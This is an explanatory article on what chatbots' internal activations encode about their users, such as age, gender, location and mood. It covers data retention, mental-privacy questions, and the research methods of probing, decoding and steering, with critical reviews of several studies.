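# Language Models' Internal Representations of Their Users and Mental Privacy

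## What a language model holds about the person using it

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude each run on one. While the program processes a conversation, its internal calculations come to carry information about the person typing: a probable country or age group, a level of expertise, sometimes a mood. The part of this information that goes on to shape the replies is the *latent user model*. (The phrase uses "model" in the sense of a picture. The language model is the program, and the user model is something that forms inside it.)

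Users ordinarily cannot see the picture a language model forms of them, but researchers have found ways to read and alter some of it while the model is running. Because parts of this picture concern what a person feels, wants or fears, the research has become part of a debate about *mental privacy*, a person's protection against unwanted access to their mental life. That debate began with brain scanners and implants.

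### From a message to a reply

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, yet a suitably prompted language model can make a plausible guess at all three from this short request.

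Monteiro and colleagues also give a fuller version of the scene, in which the user mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff tonight. Their software has a language model go through exported chats and propose conclusions about the person who wrote them. In this case it proposes a possible ongoing health problem and, at 78 per cent confidence, that the user may feel work pressure while sick. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such conclusions about themselves and gave 77 per cent of them at least four out of five for accuracy. The participants had picked about half of the 215 themselves as ones that stood out, so the result doesn't show how accurate such guesses are in general, but it does make the Alice case believable. The software worked from the text alone, without examining the chatbot's internals.

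In outline, the system first cuts Alice's message into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recalculates the list at every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it, so after a few layers the list at "again" can reflect that the word follows "fever". These lists are called *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available model that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or about 6.5 million numbers for a fifty-token message. The system uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

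A model's *weights*, by contrast, are numbers fixed during training, and they are the same for every user. Anything the model infers about Alice during the conversation must therefore be in its activations or in the text it has produced so far.

A language model infers things about its user mostly because doing so improves its predictions. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents written by people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and on what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, the next post in a web forum thread depends on its author's goals, temperament and style. This training therefore favours internal mechanisms that track the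 people behind a text, and a chatbot's user is another such person.

The second stage of training puts more direct pressure on the model to infer things about its user. Developers adjust the model towards replies that human raters prefer, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that replies fitted to the reader tend to earn better ratings. In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, and when asked for "the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the answers would have been about Japan. No one told the model where the user lives, but its replies consistently reflect a guess. In Alice's case, a good draft might depend on whether she works on a hospital ward or in a consultancy,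 and on how nervous she seems about asking.

### Transcript, memory and activations

Information about Alice can end up in four places: the chat transcript, the memory the service stores about her, the model's activations, and the recorded output of any tool run on those activations. These four differ considerably in how long they last and who can read them.

The transcript is the plain text of the conversation. In ChatGPT it stays in Alice's account until she deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or has a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has a 30-day deletion period, but *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep de-identified chats for up to five years if users have agreed to let it train on them.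 Alice can read her own transcript. OpenAI also permits a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to view chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

Stored memory is text about Alice that the service saves and feeds into later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that logs of deleted memories may remain for another 30 days. Alice can read and correct a summary of what the service remembers, though the summary may leave things out. The memory was originally a list of separate items. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, that reviews many past chats in the background and keeps rewriting an account of the user.

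Users ask for very little of what gets saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that only 84 followed a request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95 per cent of memories were unrequested. It also found personal health information in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations, so details like Alice's fever are common. Both teams identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", which would miss indirect requests, but correcting for this would probably not change such lopsided figures much. A more serious limitation is that both samples predate the June 2026 rollout and consist of the older, itemised memories.

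Monteiro and colleagues distinguish stored memories from inferences, which are easy to confuse. They define a memory as an item taken from what the user said, and an inference as a conclusion about something the user did not say. For example, "asked for sick leave in March" is a memory, and "worried about her standing at work" is an inference.

Actual memory stores are messier. Dash and colleagues had a language model label the entries and found psychological information in 52 per cent of them, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Much of this probably repeats what people had written about themselves, since 84 per cent of all the entries had a direct basis in the conversation. But Zaman and Hoque report that some temporary symptoms were saved as permanent diagnostic traits. If "woke up with a fever again" becomes "has a chronic illness", the service has drawn an inference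 and stored it as a fact about Alice. A memory store can therefore hold inferences as well as what users said. An inferred trait may also never be stored, and exist only in the activations while the system composes a reply.

Activations normally have the shortest life of all, because the machine reuses their space once it has computed the reply. The main exception is caching. At each layer, the model uses the activations to compute further numbers, called key-value states, which later tokens draw on. A provider can save these states to avoid repeating the work when the same opening text comes in again. OpenAI does this by default for developers who build products on its models. On recent models, the saved states stay available for at least 30 minutes, and the opening text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, so a short sick-leave request would qualify only if it followed a long set of instructions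 or earlier conversation. OpenAI encrypts the saved states and keeps them on the machine that holds the cache, with a limit of 24 hours.

Activations are columns of decimals that neither Alice nor anyone else can read by eye. Whoever operates the model can analyze them with tools, and anyone with suitable hardware can operate an openly released model. Deleting the activations gives Alice only limited protection, because the same weights applied to the same text produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A company that still has the transcript and the model can therefore regenerate the activations months later and examine them for something nobody had thought to look for at the time.

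### Probes, decoders and steering

The simplest of the tools is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for anxiety about work, a researcher collects conversations labelled as anxious or not, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the anxious conversations and low for the rest. To apply the probe to Alice, the researcher computes the same sum on her activations and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. None of this changes the language model. A probe detects only the property it was trained to predict, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the labels.

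A *decoder* is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. It is more flexible than a probe because someone could ask it what the user does for a living and then whether the user is married. Choi and colleagues trained theirs on up to about 109,000 artificial examples, and it could also answer questions about kinds of attributes absent from its training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a related tool that turns activations into readable text. A decoder's answers are predictions, as a probe's scores are, and they can be just as wrong even when they are fluent.

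*Steering* means changing a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. The usual method is to scale a list of numbers that represents some property and add it to the activations at one or more layers. If an engineer steered the model away from "anxious" in Alice's conversation and the draft lost its apologetic tone, that would be some evidence that a representation of her anxiety had helped produce the tone. Researchers use steering mainly to test cause and effect in this way. A provider could also use it to stop a chatbot from tailoring its answers to a trait the user never meant to disclose.

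The evidence that language models contain a model of their user is good but contested. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) both read and changed three models' beliefs about their users. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cautions that the wording of conversations alone predicts users' traits about as well as one well-known set of probes does.

Once somebody saves a probe's score or a decoder's answer, information about Alice is in the fourth place. The operator decides how long to keep this record and who sees it, and it would not appear in Alice's chat history or memory summary. Existing safety classifiers show that a label can outlast the text it came from, or reach people who never see that text. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. *Offering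 Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that sends the company the category and severity of an alert without the prompts or replies behind it. These labels concern misuse rather than anyone's anxiety, and neither company states that they come from probes.

### Reading a brain and reading a model

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device in one version, and from the applicant's writing and old online posts in the other. Everything else is the same, including the accuracy range and the employer's decision. The neural score may fall under rules written for neural data, while the text-based score may get only general data protection, or no special protection at all. UNESCO leans towards closing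 this gap in its non-binding 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, where it asks governments to consider treating non-neural data as sensitive too if the data allow inferences about mental states.

Alice's case adds a third version, in which the score comes from a probe on a chatbot's activations. Anthropic compares activations to neural activity in the human brain, and the procedures look similar because both involve recording many numbers and training a classifier to find a state of mind in them. But a brain signal comes from Alice's own body, perhaps without her choosing to reveal anything, whereas the activations come from a company's computer processing words she decided to type. The probe finds at best the model's picture of her mind, which may be wrong. That picture may also contain things she never said, and it can shape the answer she gets. Should reading it prompt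 calls for special protection of the mind, as brain-reading technology did?

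## Reading user traits with probes, and what a probe score shows

A probe can identify a user's traits correctly even if the language model hasn't inferred them. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her grandchildren have just set up her new tablet, and a probe on the model's activations labels her an older adult. The model may have inferred her probable age, or its activations may only have encoded the word "grandchildren", which the probe had learned from its training examples to associate with older users.

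*The activations encode a trait* if a classifier can predict the trait from them clearly better than chance in conversations it was not trained on. *The text gives the trait away* if a classifier can do the same from the words alone, without a language model. When the text gives a trait away, the activations will usually encode it too, because the model computes them from the text.

The activations can't hold more information about a particular user than the text does, since the model's weights are the same for everyone. But the model can combine clues from different messages, bring in knowledge from its training (such as how old people tend to be when they have grandchildren), and leave the result in a form that a simple probe can pick up. Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the activations, and *computed* if it is there because the model inferred it rather than just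 passing the words along. The claim that a chatbot has a picture of its user is about computed information, but a probe's accuracy alone only establishes that the information is decodable.

### The first user-trait probes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal representations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model from Meta. Later studies of user models copy or criticise these probes.

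Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's traits to train their probes, but found no suitable collection of real ones. They had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, write 13,900 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. A typical prompt specified that the user was male and included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." GPT-4 then guessed the traits from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88 per cent of the age conversations, 93 per cent of the gender ones and 95 per cent of those on socioeconomic status. For education, GPT-4 often couldn't decide unless the user stated it. Chen and colleagues took this agreement as a sign of good data. It is, but it also means that another program could usually tell the trait from the text.

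The researchers then ran each conversation through Llama-2-Chat. After the user's last message, they added the beginning of an answer, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its final token, 5,120 numbers per layer. The probes were linear, meaning that each based its score on a weighted sum of these numbers. Each subgroup had its own probe. For example, one probe separated older adults from everyone else.

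The researchers fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the conversations and measured accuracy on the other 20 per cent. Holding some back is essential because the age probes, with 5,120 weights and only 3,200 training conversations, could have matched every training label by coincidence. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely, and accuracy on the held-out conversations shows whether it happened anyway.

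Another reason to keep the probe linear is that a more flexible classifier can learn to do the inference itself, in which case its success reflects the classifier more than the language model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its *selectivity*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity. But this check only detects memorisation, so a probe that has learned to spot the word "grandchildren" would pass it easily.

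At the best layer, Chen and colleagues' probes correctly identified the user's age in 98 per cent of held-out conversations, socioeconomic status in 97 per cent, education in 96 per cent and gender in 94 per cent. They chose the best layer using the same conversations, which slightly inflates these figures. When they asked the chatbot for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88 per cent of conversations, so a probe can recover a trait that the chatbot won't state.

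They called these *reading probes*. They also trained *control probes*, named for their intended use in steering, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. The control probes were slightly less accurate, ranging from 91 per cent for gender to 96 per cent for age, but they avoid a problem with the reading probes. The added sentence prompts the model to guess about the user, so a reading probe may pick up something the model works out only because of that prompt. A control probe instead uses activations from the point where the model is about to answer the user's actual request.

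Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. This seems to me weak evidence of inference, because accuracy would rise with or without it. Before the first layer, the activations at the end of the added sentence are identical in every conversation, so no probe could beat chance there. Later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and that information could be an inferred age or just the word "grandchildren".

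The gender probes were also tested, without retraining, on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe reached 85 per cent and the control probe 70 per cent, on a measure where guessing gives 50. Since people wrote these comments, the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a text generator at test time. It would be more informative about the language model if there were a matching figure for a classifier that used only the words.

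They tested the probes with 19 volunteers, who chatted while a dashboard showed them the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched the participants' own descriptions 78 per cent of the time. This figure is weaker evidence of the probes' accuracy than it seems, because every participant had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Labelling everyone "adult, college-educated, female" without reading the chats would have been right over 80 per cent of the time.

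### Stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that in Chen and colleagues' data the generator conveyed users' traits mostly through stereotypes, so nobody can isolate the stereotypes' effect. They therefore built conversations from templates in which a simulated user introduces themselves and then, over six rounds, asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They collected 404 items that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men, mostly from social science articles. They added a few neutral items, such as bread.

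The user either states a group in the introduction ("Hi, I'm a woman") or doesn't, and the later items are either neutral or stereotyped. The resulting 14,000 conversations covered 13 groups and were run through three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for users who stated nothing. The probes soon classified these perfectly, which is unsurprising when the text names the group. The choice of training data matters because the probes had never seen a stereotyped item. A word-counting classifier trained on the same introductions would have no basis for connecting miso soup with any group. If the probe makes that connection, the association must come from the language model.

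In many cases it did. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe assigned the user to the stereotyped group after six rounds in which the user never stated their group. The figure for neutral conversations is in brackets.

| Group the items suggest | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98.8 (7.4) | 24.6 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Hispanic | 89.0 (0) | 53.8 (0) | 5.4 (0) |
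| Female | 92.6 (35.6) | 20.0 (0.1) | 0 (0) |
| High socioeconomic status | 66.1 (19.3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Child | 99.8 (100) | 94.8 (90.4) | 35.5 (0.9) |

Gemma's probe labelled as children nearly all users who mentioned childish things, but the bracketed figures show that it did the same to users who talked about bread. Its 99.8 per cent score is therefore not evidence that it was responding to the childish things.

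OLMo's zeros are misleading for a different reason. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured *surprisal*, which is how improbable a word is as the next one, given the model's predictions. After stereotypically female items, OLMo's least surprising completion of "I think the gender of this user is" was a word for a woman in 74 per cent of conversations, compared with 16 per cent after neutral items. The probe on the same model found no effect. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent. The failure shows only that this kind of classifier could not find the property where the researchers looked.

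The positive results are limited in two ways. First, these probes, like Chen and colleagues' reading probes, are applied after a sentence that prompts the model for a guess about the user. Second, a probe can't easily separate "this user is Asian" from "this conversation is about Asian food". The models' replies are ambiguous in the same way. When a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about visiting a festival from "my culture", Llama set it among Korean street food and K-pop. It may have inferred the user's background or just continued the topic. When users asked directly about their own race or gender, the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

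Changes in a probe's labels are harder to attribute to a mere change of topic when a cue conflicts with what the user has said. When users introduced themselves as Black and then mentioned items stereotyped as Hispanic, Gemma's probe labelled 74 per cent of them Hispanic and 24 per cent Black at the end of the conversation. With neutral items, it labelled almost all of them Black. Llama's probe still labelled 99 per cent of them Black after the stereotyped items. It was less steady on gender, labelling 91 per cent of self-described women female after neutral items but only 55 per cent after stereotypically male ones.

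Gemma's answers shifted too. When asked "What is my race?" in conversations with Black users, it named the stated group 72 per cent of the time after neutral items and 18 per cent of the time after Hispanic-coded ones. It never answered "Hispanic", although the probe would suggest that answer.

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that stereotypes can override what users say about themselves, and they found that steering the model towards the stated group largely countered this. They may be right about the override, but the probes were trained on short introductions, and in a longer conversation they may respond to whichever group has the most associations in the recent text. Six rounds of cues could then outweigh the user's opening statement in the probe's score, even if the model still had that statement available.

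### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* gives a way to measure how much of a probe's score the text already explains. The method starts with the choice of a target (such as the user's gender), simple inputs (such as word counts), and the full input (the whole conversation).

The *floor* is how well the best predictor could do with the simple inputs alone. The *ceiling* is how well the best predictor could do with the full input. *Headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor, and it is the only range in which a probe's score can show that the model has worked something out beyond the simple inputs. Garg then rescales the probe's score:

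normalised decodability = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe did only as well as the simple inputs, a negative value means it did worse, and 1 means it recovered everything the full input allows. For numerical targets, the scores are R², the share of the target's variation that a predictor explains. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy.

To estimate the floor for Chen and colleagues' attributes, Garg turned each of their released conversations into counts of its words, adjacent word pairs and short runs of characters, giving less weight to those that are common across conversations. He then trained a classifier to predict the trait from these counts, without using a language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which uses a similar baseline, points out that such a classifier works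 just like a probe, except that it learns a weight for each word rather than each activation.

Nobody can estimate the ceiling here, because inferring a trait from a conversation may take background knowledge that a few thousand labelled examples can't supply. Garg sets it to 100 per cent, the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive result. The estimated floor may be too low, since a better text classifier might raise it, and that would inflate the probes' normalised values. These values are therefore approximate.

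| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Floor from word counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% |

Gender is the probes' best case. Word counts set a floor of 92 per cent, which leaves 8 percentage points of headroom below the ceiling of 100. The reading probe scored 94 per cent, so it recovered 2 of those 8 points, or about a quarter of what the word counts missed. Garg reports this fraction as 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures.

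The 2 points amount to only about ten of the 480 test conversations. The floor is also an estimate, with an interval from 89 to 94 per cent. With a floor of 89, normalised decodability would be about 0.45, and with a floor of 94 it would be zero. Because dividing by such a small headroom amplifies noise, Garg advises comparing the raw scores instead. Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor's central estimate.

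Garg also looked at where the cues come from. The user's messages alone, without the assistant's replies, gave floors of 91 to 98 per cent, so the giveaway is in what the simulated users wrote. Some of it was the generator's own style. When Garg fitted the word-count classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 90 per cent for socioeconomic status, 88 per cent for age and 76 per cent for gender. (The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.)

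The published accuracies do not show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its users. A probe could have scored 98 per cent on these conversations whether the language model inferred the user's age perfectly or only passed the words along. The words were enough to identify the age because the generators had followed instructions to make the trait show.

### Data that could decide the question

A decisive test needs conversations in which telltale words don't give away a trait such as the user's age, but the trait can still be inferred accurately. Deleting those words isn't enough, because if no clues remain, nobody could infer the trait. The conversations must contain clues that take inference or background knowledge to use.

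For example, someone who was eight when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 is about 48 now, and someone born eight years after the explosion is about 32. Messages mentioning these facts would share most of their words, so a word-counting classifier whose training data didn't mention the explosion could hardly tell which writer was older. A language model that has learned the date could calculate both ages. If a probe trained on other kinds of age clue separated the two writers, that would be good evidence that it was reading information the model had computed.

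Training a probe on one kind of clue and testing it on another is useful outside the study of users too. In Garg's example, earlier researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probes reached 97 per cent, while a word-based classifier with the same training scored 49 per cent, which is chance. Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly trained on introductions and tested on clues such as miso soup, and I would put more weight on their result than on Chen and colleagues' higher accuracies.

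Probes have beaten text baselines on other properties of a conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a probe with a word-statistics classifier, both trained to recognise high-stakes conversations, and the classifier did much worse on the evaluation sets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a test closer to what the study of user traits needs, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues. Probes correctly identified the kind of capability a request calls for 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for text-based classifiers. A comparable set for user traits might include a retired engineer who writes in teenage slang, or a child who asks about pensions for a school project.

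Garg's word counts predicted gender with 95 per cent accuracy on the conversations written by GPT-3.5 but only 77 per cent on those written by Llama-2-Chat, leaving up to 23 points for a probe to gain. Chen and colleagues' published score pools the two sources. Scoring their probe separately on the Llama-2-Chat conversations would require no new conversations and would show whether it found information in the activations that the word counts missed. Some of the 23 points may be impossible to gain because the conversations are vague.

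Conversations by real people who have reported their own traits would be even better test data, although *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that probes score low on them. Any such test should also include fuller controls, like those in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models represent who wrote a text. It compares its probes with classifiers based on words, on character sequences and on 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. It also tests a probe on the numbers that represent each token before the network processes them, and repeats the procedure with shuffled labels.

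A probe that clearly beat all of these would show that the model had computed something about the user, but not that the model used it. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the language model, and its success shows only a correlation between the activations and the property, not whether the property plays any part in the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the model did not need them for its task. To find out whether a trait affects the reply, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

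## Testing whether the model uses what it represents about the user

Suppose a retired engineer writes in teenage slang, and a chatbot represents him as a teenager and suggests a revision timetable. Researchers who grade probes against users' real traits would count a probe that labels him an older adult as correct, even though it missed the representation that led to the reply. To explain the reply, they need to know how the model represents the user, accurately or not.

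The engineer can state his age, but the only evidence of the age the model attributes to him is in its activations and replies. Researchers call this attributed age the model's "belief", meaning that the model answers as it would if he were a teenager. Using the word doesn't commit them to a view on whether language models have minds.

### Revealed belief

Choi and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce built their study around *revealed belief*, which is what a model assumes about the user, as inferred from its answers to later questions that depend on that assumption. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. Because the question doesn't ask the model to guess where the user lives, the model has no such request to refuse.

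To measure a revealed belief, they add such a question to a conversation and have the model answer it several times. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the trait value that the answer assumes, or "none of the above". Averaging these choices gives a probability for each value, and the revealed belief is the most probable one.

The added question can distort the result. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. The model also tends to default to the United States as the user's location, so an answer naming a licence office in Ohio is much weaker evidence than one naming an office in Tokyo.

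Choi and colleagues require *consistency* and *control* of any tool that reads a user model from activations. Consistency means that the tool's output matches the revealed belief. Control means that changing the activations to switch the tool's output from "female" to "male" also switches the model's later answers, for instance from women's to men's clothes when the user asks what to wear to a wedding.

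Consistency alone is open to the same doubt as a probe's accuracy, since a program that only detects the word "grandchildren" could predict that the model will suggest retirement activities. A tool is less likely to pass the control test by accident. But even a tool that passes both tests may not have found the one place where the model represents the user, and Choi and colleagues accept that there may be no such place.

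### Reading beliefs with a decoder

Training a decoder to report beliefs takes many examples in which the belief is already known. Choi and colleagues listed 80 attributes and generated short background instructions that each reveal the value of one attribute, for example that the user exercises a few times a month. They paired each instruction with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day.

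They kept a pair only if the model's answer revealed the intended value, and did so with higher probability than its answer to the same question without the instruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs met both conditions, about one in five. Some of the others were poor examples, but the low share suggests that a model can be told a fact about the user and still give an answer that doesn't noticeably depend on it.

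The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives activations only from the user's question, not from the background instruction, where it could have read the trait directly. It can therefore decode the user's exercise habits only if information about them has reached the tokens of a question about calories.

The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with survey answers about the participants. Choi and colleagues could reliably measure revealed beliefs only for gender and only in Llama 3.1 8B. Two requests worked, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for the user's obituary. The researchers kept the conversations in which both responses revealed the same gender.

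The decoder matched users' actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. Probes are usually trained on labels for users' real traits, so this is a reason to doubt that such probes measure what the model believes. Part of the gap may arise because the probe used only the last five tokens at one layer, while the decoder had far more information.

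The 73 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how often Llama took these users to be men. If it did so 70 per cent of the time, a decoder that always answered "male" would do almost as well. The comparison also didn't include a classifier that predicts the revealed belief from the words alone, which would have provided a floor like Garg's text-only one.

Asking the model directly takes little effort, but it may work less well on larger models. On the PRISM conversations, Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the user's gender 26 per cent of the time when asked an open question and 6 per cent of the time when given options. Its decoder reached 47 per cent, which is no better than guessing at random between man and woman.

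A small study on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.2 3B. Probes separated four age groups with up to 95 per cent accuracy on the synthetic conversations from the dashboard study, but when asked for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". Steering the model towards the correct group improved its answers, but this is weak evidence that it had already identified the age group, because the steering itself supplied the right answer.

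### Why reading is easier than steering

Choi and colleagues tested whether they could use the decoder to control the language model. To change a user's apparent country from Switzerland to Lebanon, they wrote ten questions with answers that fit Lebanon. They calculated which small changes to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give those answers, and applied them in 20 steps. They then put the altered activations back into the language model and checked whether it now treated the user as Lebanese.

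The outcome depended on whether the decoder used activations from a single middle layer or from every layer. Neither version was clearly better at reading. In the steering test, both soon gave the new answer, but only the all-layer version also reliably changed the language model's behaviour. With the single-layer version, the model mostly behaved as before.

Adjusting activations until a decoder's output changes can leave the information the model actually uses unchanged. The model may also hold the information in several places, and an edit has to reach all those that affect the reply, even though a decoder can read the information from any one of them. When researchers alter layer 15, for example, the model can still use the unaltered activations in layers 1 to 14 as it generates the reply.

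Access to every layer isn't sufficient for steering either. Another version of the decoder, which used the key-value states from all layers, read about as well as the others but could not steer the model's replies. A decoder trained on more general data read one test set almost perfectly but steered worse than the decoder trained on user attributes. How well a decoder reads is therefore a poor guide to whether researchers can use what it finds to change the reply.

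Choi and colleagues also tried to control the model without using the decoder to choose the changes. They looked for individual *neurons* (units inside a layer that each output one number) that strongly influenced which country the model assigned to a user. They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one example, a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew asks for a fact box, and the researchers adjust the France neurons while the model processes the request.

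Pushing these neurons harder made "France" more probable as the country in the fact box. The decoders' answers tracked this shift reasonably closely, although their training had included no such changes. The single-layer decoder did as well here as the all-layer one, so its earlier failure doesn't mean that it was reading something irrelevant. It could detect a change in the model's belief, even though it was little help in finding how to produce one.

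### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues trained one tool for both reading and steering. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI and emotional state. They averaged the model's probabilities over several wordings and orders of the options. The result for education might be 80 per cent "university" and 20 per cent "school".

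The experiment then uses two copies of the model, whose weights stay fixed. The *teacher* copy processes the conversation without the questions. A *read map*, a grid of weights called A, condenses the teacher's activations from one layer at the last token into a *user vector* of 128 numbers.

user vector = A × teacher's activations

The *student* copy sees a multiple-choice question and nothing of the conversation. A *write map*, B, expands the user vector to the original size and adds it to the student's activations at the same layer:

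new activations = student's activations + B × user vector

The student then answers. Training adjusts A and B to bring the student's probabilities, q, close to the probabilities, p, that the model gave when it had the conversation in view. The size of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over conversations and attributes:

loss = sum over the options of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If p is 80 and 20 per cent and the student's probabilities are 50 and 50 per cent, the loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The student can match conversation-specific beliefs only by using information that passes through the 128 numbers.

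A match shows that the answer was decodable from the teacher's activations before anyone asked the question, but not that the model had already computed it. The user vector might contain a clue, such as that the user has a thesis supervisor, and the student might infer "university" only after receiving the question.

To steer the model, Holmov and colleagues average the user vectors of conversations in which the model took the user for a man, do the same for women, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference and add it to the model's activations through the write map. They then measure the *flip rate*, the share of multiple-choice answers that change, and compare it with the flip rates from two other methods: steering with the same kind of difference between raw activations, and adding a random vector of the same size.

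| Model | Through the user vector | With raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random column is a baseline, since a hard enough push in any direction will change some answers. Qwen is especially sensitive, and a random push accounts for just over half of its 51 per cent. Replacing the trained write map with a random one made steering less effective for 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. The trained map evidently writes to a part of the activations that the models respond to strongly.

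The comparison gives the write map an advantage because, unlike raw activations, it was trained specifically to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the flip rate counts those changes. Changes in ordinary replies would be more convincing evidence. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples, including a changed film recommendation and a story with a different protagonist.

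The edits were also imprecise. Steering one attribute in Llama changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of this could be reasonable, since a model that represents a user as poorer might also revise its estimate of their education. But if steering income also changes the model's representation of the user's gender and mood, a change in the reply can't be attributed to income alone.

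The intent a model attributes to its user can matter as much as the identity it attributes to them. Holmov and colleagues and *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* both report that this attributed intent affects which requests the model refuses.

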